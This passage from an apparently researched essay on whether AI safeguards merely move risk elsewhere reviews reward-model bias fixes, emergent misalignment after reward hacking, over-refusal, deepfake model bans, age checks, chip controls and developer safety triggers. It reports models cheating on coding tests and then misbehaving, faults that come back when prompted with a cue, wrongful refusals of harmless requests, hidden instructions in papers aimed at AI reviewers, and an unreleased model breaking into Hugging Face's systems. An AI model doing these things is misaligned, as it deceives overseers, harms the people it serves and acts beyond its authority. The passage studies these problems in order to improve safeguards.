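One of the two methods they retested shows that a fix can succeed on the measure used to test it and still leave a model biased. The method, published by Huang and colleagues, is designed to remove the part of a score that depends on length. It reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers to all questions. However, reward models are used to choose between answers to the same question. When Lamparth and colleagues compared only those answers on one set of questions, all four of the newer reward models favoured shorter ones. In three of them, this bias was stronger than the original length bias,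 whichever direction that had taken.

On a set of maths problems, the corrected reward models favoured longer answers instead. One model's accuracy at picking the best of several solutions fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The other method, by Fein and colleagues, improved the chosen answers for four of five reward models. Some researchers worked on both that method and *Reward Bias Substitution*, so an independent comparison would be useful.

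Correcting several biases at once might make it less likely that a fault reappears in another form. But *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) notes that methods for specific biases generally tackle only one, which researchers have to identify first. Combining several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the models often share the same errors.

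### Safety training that worked in chat but not in other tasks

A fix can also remove a fault from the situations it covers but leave it in others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models at Anthropic that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The models also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to programming, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

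The researchers then gave the models safety training with chat-style prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this eliminated the misbehaviour in chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of it remained in some agentic tests, where a model carries out a task by taking a series of actions.

The problem here is more that safety training missed some of the misbehaviour than that it moved it elsewhere. The training removed at least 30% of the misbehaviour even in agentic tasks, and these figures don't show that it made the models behave worse there. But a developer who tests a model only in chat may conclude that the fault has gone and give the model more freedom to act.

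In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the original problem with four openly available models. The models learned to cheat in most of the runs where the prompt described how, but this did not consistently lead to wider misbehaviour. In one run that taught the cheats through invented documents, a model misbehaved 65% of the time on a test called Frame Colleague but 5.5% or less on the three other tests reported. They did not repeat the comparison between chat and agentic tests after safety training, so their results neither support nor undermine that finding.

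MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried a remedy called inoculation prompting. They told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, so that it would be less likely to associate cheating with other bad behaviour. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the technique reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude. Golechha and colleagues got less clear results. In their runs, misbehaviour on two of the tests was highest with inoculation prompts.

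### Faults that return with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues tested three remedies for emergent misalignment, including inoculation prompting, and found that each could leave a fault that reappears when a prompt resembles the training data.

The first remedy was to mix bad training examples with good ones. Researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure computer code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model then gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers told it to format its answers like computer code, the rate of misaligned answers rose to 22.3%, although the questions had nothing to do with programming.

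Adding good examples afterwards worked much better. A model trained first on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the same formatting instruction. The extra training had removed nearly all of the fault, though the rate was still higher than without the instruction.

Inoculation prompting gave the most worrying result. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers, written in an unusual format, that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. When they later asked for that format, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. They then repeated the training with an inoculation prompt, an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In nine runs out of ten, this largely or completely stopped the model from calling itself Hitler when the instruction was absent.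 When the instruction was present, the model called itself Hitler almost 100% of the time. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes brought the behaviour back.

Here the remedy seems to have made the fault worse in one situation while nearly removing it from another. But this test measured what name the model gave. On other questions, the remedy reduced misaligned answers from 11% to 6% without the instruction, and they rose only to 13% with it. A different inoculation prompt worked better, and the fault returned only when the researchers used very similar wording.

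Changing how the model learns can reduce the problem. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under its inoculation prompt 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. These small experiments adjusted finished models, so they don't show how often such faults survive a large developer's full training process. A developer who doesn't know which training examples were bad will also struggle to guess which cue to test.

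Other 2026 results also suggest that remedies don't work reliably everywhere. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training a model on invented documents does not prevent the misalignment that follows from cheating. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that safety training can increase or reduce harmful misalignment, depending on how the training tasks are designed. Training a model against a monitor can also move a fault to where the monitor can't detect it, so fewer alarms don't prove that the fault is gone.

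### Wrongful refusals

Safety training can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. A model that has learned to refuse requests about killing may refuse to help. Graham and Wiener would classify this as a risk transformation, because training that protects potential victims of dangerous answers can leave other people's legitimate questions unanswered.

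This problem has a similar cause to the one with length and confidence. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, but those requests also contain harmless wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models learn to refuse in response to both the harmful content and the harmless wording, and that accounting for the harmless wording during training gives a better balance between safety and helpfulness. This explanation may be incomplete. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) says that existing methods give only a limited understanding of why models refuse harmless requests even when every training example is correctly labelled.

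The number of wrongful refusals varies greatly between methods. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested several safeguards on ordinary questions about subjects such as mathematics, programming and science, and on harmless requests that contain alarming words. One method, called Deep Alignment, often caused models to refuse more than 10% of harmless requests. The researchers' own method refused almost none and also gave better protection. This is a good reason to doubt that every increase in safety must make models worse for legitimate users, though independent tests would be more convincing than results from the method's inventors.

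*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compared methods on 500 harmless requests and a standard set of harmful ones. One method, R2D, refused most harmful requests but often refused many more harmless ones too. SafeChain refused fewer harmless requests but gave limited protection. The researchers' new method achieved a better balance, though they acknowledge that it still refused a significant number of harmless requests in some settings.

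A refusal can also be a side effect of fixing something else. Miao and colleagues (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, trained models with a length penalty and found that answer quality still declined late in training. The remaining problem was overly cautious refusals. The researchers showed this with examples and didn't measure whether models trained without the penalty refused less, so this is only weak evidence that the penalty caused the refusals.

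Testers need to measure both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, as *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) does in a large audit of language models. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test with only harmful requests. Even a score that combines both errors can mislead if harmful requests make up a much larger share of the test than of the requests the model would receive in use.

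As with the automated check on uploaded images, a larger share of a model's refusals are mistakes when abuse is rare. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, 95% of its refusals are correct in a test with equal numbers of each. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful in ordinary use, fewer than 2% of its refusals are correct.

The harm from these refusals depends on what the users wanted. Someone who asked how to stop a computer program can rephrase the question or look up the answer in a minute, but a user who wanted to know which medicines are dangerous to combine may give up or take the question to a service with weaker safeguards.

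## Has risk moved between AI services, groups of people or countries?

Researchers have looked for displaced risk after several restrictions on AI and the internet, but none of these cases has evidence as good as the British gas figures. The main difficulty is that AI use has grown so fast that harm would often have increased anyway where a safeguard didn't apply. An evaluator who ignores this growth will mistake the increase for displacement.

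### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai is a website where people share AI image generators. Most of the files are adapters, small add-ons that teach a general image model one style, character or person. Someone who downloads an adapter that imitates an actress can make as many pictures of her as they like.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 Civitai models tagged "Celebrity" at the end of 2024. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. Not all the targets were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) used Civitai's own marker for real people and counted 33,804 adapters in January 2025. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) found 323 paid requests for fakes of real people on Civitai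 over about 15 months.

Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people on its own pages but couldn't control what users made at home. In May 2025 it banned the models used to make such images, blaming pressure from payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. This is more than either earlier count, but users had added almost 2,400 models in December 2024 alone, and five more months at that rate would have brought the total to about 46,000.

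The ban was very strong on Civitai but covered no other site. Users had begun copying the models before Civitai removed them, and 404 Media later found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face, a much larger site that hosts all kinds of AI models. The reporter worked from a list of deleted files that Wagner and Cetinic had supplied, so these were almost certainly the same models. The copies' generic names made them hard to find with an ordinary search.

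Tensor.Art, a site similar to Civitai, also "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Payment processors had put pressure on both companies, so Tensor.Art's restrictions weren't a benefit of Civitai's ban, but they left users with fewer places to go. Users could still go to Hugging Face. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that a study by the non-profit AI Forensics found lax safeguards there against sexual images of real people.

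### Why counting files doesn't measure harm

About one in ten of the deleted models turned up on Hugging Face. This doesn't show that d is 0.1 in the net-effect formula, or that the ban prevented 90% of the harm, because one file can produce thousands of images or none. Deletion also affects only people who would have downloaded the file later, since anyone who downloaded it before the ban still has it.

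Some files are also used far more than others. In Hawkins and colleagues' data, the 100 most popular models made up 0.3% of the total but almost 10% of the downloads. The 5,000 copies could account for much more than a tenth of future use if users saved the popular models first, or less if they saved whatever they happened to have.

People can now make sexual AI images of a real person without an adapter, a model made to depict that person. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined 24,105 sexual AI images and videos of real people on 4chan, an anonymous forum. About 56% showed people who were not celebrities. Making an adapter used to require a collection of photographs, which made famous people easier targets, but newer tools need only one photograph. The number of adapters could therefore fall while the number of victims rises.

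The number of victims or of images in circulation would be a better measure, but the sites that share models don't record either. Hawkins and colleagues thought such figures were unlikely ever to be easily available, because people download the models and use them on their own computers.

### What happened to the models later

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight sites for image models that openly offered something the sites' own rules prohibit or restrict, such as sexual content or copies of protected characters. They found 23,947 such models, counting each version and copy separately. About 12% were no longer on their original site but were still available through an archive that publishes no content rules.

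*From Celebrities to Anyone* gives a much higher figure for one archive, where 63% of the sexual models that 4chan users shared had disappeared from their original site at least once. The two figures describe different groups. A forum whose members want prohibited models will share many that other sites have removed, so the 63% doesn't show how much of the whole supply remains available after deletion.

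Wang and colleagues also found a surge of copying on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its general content rules. The archive gained almost half of the models in their collection that date from April on that day. The timing suggests that the new rules prompted the copying, but the surge came before the ban on content depicting real people, and most of the models in the collection had nothing to do with real people. People were also copying models rather than moving away from Civitai, which gained 451 new models of the prohibited or restricted kinds in April and 446 in May.

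By May 2026, only 935 of the models on the eight sites openly imitated real people, compared with more than 34,000 on Civitai alone before the ban. The counts aren't directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues searched for a limited list of words and would have missed copies with generic names. Even so, such a large difference suggests the ban made these models much harder for casual users to find.

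*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) offers weaker evidence in the other direction. It analysed 282,154 comments from a 4chan board between June and November 2025. Mentions of models and other tools rose briefly in July and August, which the paper calls "possible displacement" from Civitai. But the data begin after the ban, so we can't tell whether mentions were unusually high that summer. One user complained in July that they couldn't find replacements for models of two celebrities, which suggests that the ban was an obstacle for at least some people.

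### Did a new law and a closure move deepfakes elsewhere?

The most careful attempt to measure displacement concerns two other events that spring. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later, MrDeepfakes, a large website for sexual deepfakes, closed after a service provider dropped it.

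Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied 4chan and two other sites, which they don't name, using a method called synthetic control. For each site, they combined several sections with other kinds of pornography into a weighted average that had closely followed the deepfake section before the events. They used this average to estimate how the deepfake section would have developed without the events.

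| Section | Extra posts a week | Extra newly active contributors a week |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes | 737 | 111 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | 103 | 11 |
| 4chan, requests | 3,294 | Unknown, because users are anonymous |

To check whether these increases could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for sections that the events should not have affected. On sites A and B, the section in the table stood out more than any other. The 4chan section in the table also stood out most, but with only ten sections to compare, this would happen by chance one time in ten. Two other sections on site B, "Fakes" and "Celebrities", showed no significant change.

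Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events mainly moved activity to other sites. The results are good evidence that deepfakes didn't decline on these three sites, but weaker evidence that they moved there from elsewhere. On site A, the increase began in mid-March, well before the vote. Users may have anticipated the law or reacted to a British law whose first deadline fell that month. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations, and Civitai's ban also fell within the study period.

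Ordinary pornography is also an imperfect comparison for AI images. If better image generators were increasing the number of deepfakes everywhere in 2025, the other sections would not show it, and the method would include that growth in the estimated effect of the law and the closure.

MrDeepfakes also seems too small to explain the increase. By the figures that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite, it had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or around 134 a week. Site A alone gained more than five times as many a week. MrDeepfakes had 1,880 contributors in all, while site A gained about 2,550 more newly active contributors in 23 weeks than the comparison predicted, although someone who returned after a two-month break could be counted twice. MrDeepfakes may have been busier towards the end, but most of the increase probably came from growth or from people who had never used it.

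The figures for 4chan are harder to interpret because they count requests rather than images. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts, 86% asked for a sexual fake of a real person, and most of the targets seemed to be private individuals such as classmates and colleagues. But on the other 4chan board, Medeiros and colleagues found that only 62 of 17,702 requests received an image in reply.

This evidence suggests that some uploaders would move if the government adopted the strict rule it is considering for the largest hosting sites. It doesn't show that the rule would do more harm than good.

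### Restricted access to the strongest models

As open-weight models improve, safeguards on the strongest closed models, which only their developers control, cover a shrinking share of people's access to any given dangerous ability.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in computer hacking (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). If the lag stays the same, restricting a closed model keeps its hacking abilities from the general public for about half a year.

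How much that time helps depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose a new model can find flaws in widely used software. Defenders with the model would need eight months to fix the flaws, and criminals with it would do 10 units of harm a month until then. If the developer releases the model to everyone at once, the total harm is 80 units. If only defenders have it for the first six months, and criminals then get an equivalent open-weight model, two months of repairs remain and the total harm is 20 units.

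| Lag before criminals have an equivalent model | Harm if defenders start at once | Harm if defenders start when criminals do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 |
| 3 months | 50 | 80 |
| 6 months | 20 | 80 |
| 8 months | 0 | 80 |

A restriction can prevent most of the harm even if open-weight models will catch up, but the developer has to give defenders access and they have to use it before then. If they don't, the restriction only postpones the harm.

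In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations to secure their software, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The selected organisations therefore had about two months before the public got a version with safeguards, and probably longer before anyone could download an equivalent without them.

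That June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If Mythos mostly helps people exploit flaws, giving it to defenders first may be less useful than in the example, because defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it.

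None of this measures how much risk has moved. A lag shows when criminals could switch to an open-weight model, but not how many have switched or how many attacks the restriction prevented. A restriction can also leave some defenders worse off than others. For example, a small hospital outside the programme can't test its own software with the model, although it benefits if its suppliers can.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

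Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023. It objected to how OpenAI had collected personal data to train ChatGPT and to the lack of an age check. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks while most of Europe kept access, which made the suspension a natural experiment.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied Italy's ChatGPT ban by comparing more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries who published code on GitHub, a site for sharing software. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Data on internet searches and network use showed a significant increase in Italians' use of tools for bypassing online restrictions.

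A fall of half is surprisingly large, given that the chatbot was only four months old. A later version of the paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used daily data on more than 36,000 programmers. It found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code during the suspension, while experienced ones did less well on routine tasks. We therefore can't say with confidence whether the suspension reduced programmers' output overall.

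The rise in people using circumvention tools is more convincing because it began suddenly and only one country had imposed the restriction. It isn't clear how many of these people reached ChatGPT. Those who did were still giving OpenAI their data, so the suspension didn't protect them. It failed to stop them from using ChatGPT, rather than moving them to a worse service. Neither study measured whether Italians' privacy improved or suffered.

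The suspension may have done more good through the changes OpenAI made to end it. The company gave users more information about how it handled their data and let people across the European Union object to the use of their data for training. Someone who counted only what happened in Italy during those four weeks would miss this benefit.

### Age checks on websites

In January 2023, Louisiana became the first American state to require pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages rather than just ask. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (Liu and Scheffler, 2026) reports that 25 states had such laws by January 2026. The laws are relevant here, though they aren't AI safeguards, because several AI services now check ages too. States adopted the laws at different times, which makes their effects easier to study.

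David Lang and colleagues used this variation in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), another synthetic control study. They published their plan before analysing the data, which made it harder to choose a method because it gave a striking result. In states with a law, Google searches for the largest site that obeyed it fell by 51%. Searches for the largest site that ignored it rose by 48%, and searches for services that can hide a user's location rose by 24%.

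These percentages start from different totals, so they don't mean that nearly everyone moved. Searches also don't measure visits, since people can type in an address or use a bookmark. Most importantly, the data don't separate 13-year-olds from adults who dislike showing identification. If only adults moved, the laws may have protected children and somewhat inconvenienced adults. But some children may have ended up on sites with worse content and less moderation if they moved too.

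Age checks also create a new risk for adults, because they link people's identities to something they may want to keep private. Liu and Scheffler found that 16 of the 25 states explicitly accept traditional identity documents. To limit this risk, 18 states prohibit companies from keeping personal information after the check and five prohibit keeping it at any time, while Virginia has no such rule.

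*X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, 2026) lists incidents that show the danger is real. A company that checks ages was breached in 2024, and in 2025 attackers obtained images of government identity documents from a supplier to the chat service Discord. Discord estimated that about 70,000 users were affected.

The same list includes older breaches at dating and pornography sites, such as the theft of data on roughly 36 million Ashley Madison users in 2015. These breaches show how harmful a leak could be, but they happened before the current laws, so they don't show that age checks caused one. An evaluator should count only the extra leaks and extra leaked information that result from age checks. Nobody seems to have estimated this for all the laws together, and it would be hard to compare with any reduction in children's exposure, which nobody has measured well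 either.

### Controls on chip exports

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, partly to slow the development of AI with military uses. The controls could fail because restricted chips still reach China or because Chinese companies manage without them. Only the second is displacement, because smuggling just means that the controls stop fewer chips.

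*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Smuggling almost certainly occurs, since American prosecutors have charged people with it. But the estimate is too uncertain to show whether export controls stop most of the trade or only make it more expensive.

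China has also increased its production of AI chips. Jeffrey Kessler, an American official responsible for export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The controls probably caused some of the increase, because Chinese companies that can't buy the best foreign chips have more reason to buy Huawei's. But the Chinese government had subsidised domestic chipmaking since at least 2014, and the industry would have grown anyway.

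The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the original limits. The United States didn't restrict those chips until October 2023. DeepSeek reported that the final training took 2,048 of them and cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. People often cite DeepSeek as proof that the controls encouraged more efficient AI, but the model is at least as clear evidence that the first version of the rule had a badly chosen threshold.

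AI was already becoming more efficient before the controls. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A company with few chips has a stronger reason to save computing power, but a company with many can use the same techniques to build a better model. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. This suggests that the controls held it back, even if they also made it use computing power more carefully.

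To show that the controls displaced risk, researchers would need to estimate how quickly Chinese chipmaking and efficiency would have improved without them. This is hard because there is no comparable country without the controls, and almost every large AI developer was trying to become more efficient during the same period.

### Safeguards against AI misuse in peer review

Scientific journals and conferences ask other researchers to review papers before publication. AI can now write papers and reviews quickly, and some authors have hidden instructions in their papers to influence AI reviewers. Journals and conferences have responded with rules on disclosure, limits on submissions and software that tries to detect AI-written text.

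*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 230 publications and institutional records and concludes that safeguards shift work, errors and risks onto other people. Someone has to verify what a detector flags, honest authors have to document how they used AI, and an editor who uploads an unpublished paper to an outside service may breach its confidentiality. Graham and Wiener would call this a risk transformation, because the safeguards protect the scientific record while the new burden falls on authors and reviewers.

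The best-known evidence of false accusations comes from outside peer review. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors. On average, the detectors wrongly classified 61% of 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but made very few such mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren. The study shows that false accusations can fall mainly on one group, but the 61% is not an estimate for conferences today, because newer detectors may be much better and scientific papers differ from test essays.

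False accusations, like wrongful refusals, make up a larger share of all flagged cases when abuse is rare, so their share can rise because a safeguard works. Suppose a conference receives 20,000 papers, 2,000 of which break its rules on AI, and its detector catches 80% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It correctly flags 1,600 papers and wrongly flags 180. If the rules then deter most offenders and only 200 of 20,000 papers break them the following year, the detector correctly flags 160 and wrongly flags 198. The conference should judge the rules by the 1,800 offences they prevented as well as by these false accusations, although that benefit does little for the people wrongly accused.

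These errors wouldn't have occurred without the detectors, so they can't be part of an existing trend. But reviewers would have had more work even without new rules, because submissions were already growing as AI made papers easier to write. Wang and colleagues found much less direct evidence about how authors adapt to a conference's policy than about the misuse itself. We don't know how many offenders stop and how many just become harder to detect.

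### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the cases by how well the evidence shows that something moved because of the safeguard.

| Rank | Case | Best evidence of movement or a new burden | What might have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age checks | Searches shifted to a site that ignored the law | Some leaks of personal data |
| 2 | Civitai | More than 5,000 deleted models reappeared on another site | Most of the growth in deepfakes on other forums |
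| 3 | Italy | Use of circumvention tools rose suddenly | Little of the rise, given its timing |
| 4 | Chip exports | Restricted chips reached China | Much of the growth in Chinese chipmaking and efficiency |
| 5 | Peer review | Detectors wrongly accused honest writers in tests | Most of the growth in reviewers' work |
| 6 | Restricted models | Open-weight models gain similar abilities months later | The improvement in open-weight models |

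Age checks come first because the researchers had many states to compare and fixed their method in advance. The movement of files from Civitai is even more certain, but its effect on the number of victims is unknown. People reacted clearly but briefly to Italy's suspension, mostly by trying to keep using the same service. In the bottom three cases, there is evidence of leaks, burdens or opportunities to switch, but researchers could attribute hardly any displacement to the safeguard.

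Movement is also much easier to prove than harm. None of these studies measured in the same units both the harm a safeguard prevented and the harm it caused elsewhere, so none can give a reliable value for dk. This evidence is far from enough to establish whether AI safeguards merely move risk around.

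## How can a safeguard be built so that it is checked and corrected?

Nobody can yet say in advance how much harm an AI safeguard will move elsewhere, so whoever adopts one needs a way to find out and to change the safeguard. David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why such changes get harder with time. While a technology is new, a government can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. Early in the twentieth century, for example, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and companies depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

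Collingridge described a dilemma similar to the evidence dilemma but drew a more practical conclusion. He recommended decisions whose mistakes are easy to notice and correct, because he didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem. A developer can adjust a filter in an afternoon but can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Safeguards can also be hard to correct, as a law would be if it required every host to build an expensive consent-checking system.

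### Planning the next measure in advance

Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues turned this advice into a planning method in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013). Planners who use it:

1. decide what the current measure has to achieve, and list the measures that could strengthen or replace it
2. work out the conditions in which each measure would stop being good enough
3. map which measures can follow which, and which early choices would rule out later ones
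4. choose a first measure and prepare for the next
5. choose signposts, the things they will monitor, and a trigger for each, the value at which work on the next measure must begin
6. monitor the signposts, and switch when one of them reaches its trigger

The second step doesn't require probabilities. Planners may not know whether the sea will have risen a metre by 2080 or by 2130, but they can calculate that a particular wall will be too low once it has.

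London's flood defences are a working example. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates, has protected the city since 1982, but it will eventually be inadequate if the sea keeps rising. Under the *Thames Estuary 2100* plan, adopted in 2012, the Environment Agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the defences, and keeps land free for a new barrier. The plan doesn't prescribe one sized for the worst forecast. The agency has until 2040 to decide how to replace or upgrade the old barrier, so that the work is finished by 2070. After the plan's first ten-year review, the agency moved the date for raising riverside walls upstream from 2065 to 2050.

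An AI safeguard is harder to plan this way because uploaders, unlike the sea, react to what a regulator announces, and AI tools can change more in a year than the Thames does in decades.

### A plan for detecting displaced risk

Suppose the government adopts the strict rule, under which the largest hosting sites must check consent and keep removed sexual images from coming back. The government should first list where the harm might move, with help from people who run victims' helplines, moderate large sites or study the forums where people request these images. For each destination it needs at least one indicator, preferably one that the regulated companies don't supply.

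| Where the harm might go | Indicator | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller hosting sites | Share of images removed from the largest sites that reappear on a fixed list of smaller ones within 30 days | The regulator, using digital fingerprints of the images |
| Foreign hosts that ignore complaints | Share of removal requests still unanswered after a week | Victims' helplines |
| Private messages | Share of new cases in which people shared the image only privately | Victims' helplines |
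| Anonymous forums | Weekly requests for sexual fakes of real people | University researchers |
| Viewers who make their own images instead | Monthly downloads of image models that depict real people | Researchers, from sites that publish download counts |
| Lawful uploaders | Share of removals that a site reverses on appeal | The largest sites, with spot checks |
| People who have to prove consent | Number whose identity documents leak | The data protection authority |

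The last two rows cover harms of a different type from the one the rule targets.

The government should then record baseline figures for a year, ending before it announces the rule. People copied models from Civitai the day after it tightened its general content rules, and one deepfake section grew for weeks before Congress voted on the TAKE IT DOWN Act. If uploaders have already started to move when the baseline begins, the figures will miss some of the displacement.

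Starting the rule in some regions before others makes it easier to tell its effects from growth that would have happened anyway. The sites could apply the rule by the uploader's location, starting in a randomly chosen half of the country's regions six months before the rest. The government should count victims by where they live, wherever the images appear. Comparing sites would be misleading, because an uploader can switch sites in seconds.

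This works because many targets are classmates or colleagues of the person who wants the image. If an uploader in an early region moves to a foreign site, the victim probably still lives in that region, so the displaced harm counts against the rule. Uploaders in the later regions have no reason to move yet. The comparison fails for celebrities, whose images may come from anywhere, so the government should count them separately. It also fails if the large sites apply the rule everywhere at once because that is easier.

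A survey could measure the total effect, but it would have to be large. Suppose 1% of people a year learn that someone has made such an image of them, and the rule would cut this by 54% without displacement. By the usual statistical standards, a survey would need about 4,000 people in each group to show that the rule works, but nearly 50,000 in each group to distinguish no displacement from a dk of 0.29. The cheaper indicators in the table are therefore needed to show where to look for displacement, even though none of them measures dk.

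If harm on the largest sites falls by 54 units but total harm falls by only 40, then 14 units have appeared elsewhere and dk is 14/54, or about 0.26. The government should decide before the launch the highest dk it will accept. If the costs are those in the earlier loss table, baseline harm is 100, and the weaker rule's dk is a sixth of the strict rule's, the weaker rule becomes the better choice once the strict rule's dk passes about 0.29.

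The trigger has to be lower than that, because changing the rule takes time. If dk is rising by 0.02 a month and it takes five months to collect the figures and bring in the weaker rule, the government must start when dk reaches 0.19. If passing a new law would take two years, dk would rise by 0.48 and no trigger would be early enough. In that case, the legislature would have to approve both rules at the outset and let the regulator bring in the weaker one.

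It also has to decide what happens if the results are inconclusive, which is quite likely with numbers like these. Otherwise, supporters and opponents of the rule will both cite the results in their favor, because they neither show displacement nor rule it out.

### Triggers in developers' safety frameworks

The leading AI companies already use triggers. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the levels of ability it considers dangerous, so that it has some time to respond. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and argues that companies shouldn't set such thresholds alone.

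Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage organisations that rely on them, and one for AI that automates research. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy doesn't specify in advance which tests would show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic dropped its predefined tests in 2024 because they might miss new risks or be too cautious, and now relies on detailed arguments about risk. This is reasonable while the tests are poor, but outsiders can less easily check whether a model has crossed a threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy rests mainly on trust because it is so flexible and the company can rewrite it at any time.

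OpenAI had to act on one of its triggers in 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* covers AI abilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. When OpenAI published the second version in April 2025, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described the "Critical" threshold for hacking as sounding extremely high. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that its unreleased model Astra might have reached that threshold.

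OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by stopping one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, putting its largest planned training run on hold and requiring much stricter isolation for any work involving Astra. Automated monitors now check the model whenever it uses tools, and monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model met the threshold, and the company released it two days later with stronger protections.

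This is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept a real setback because of its own safety standards. It is weaker evidence that the trigger caused the slowdown, because OpenAI also gives a second reason, which is that another of its unreleased models had recently broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had not designated that model Critical, since Astra was the first to receive that designation. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023.

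### Relaxing a safeguard because a competitor has none

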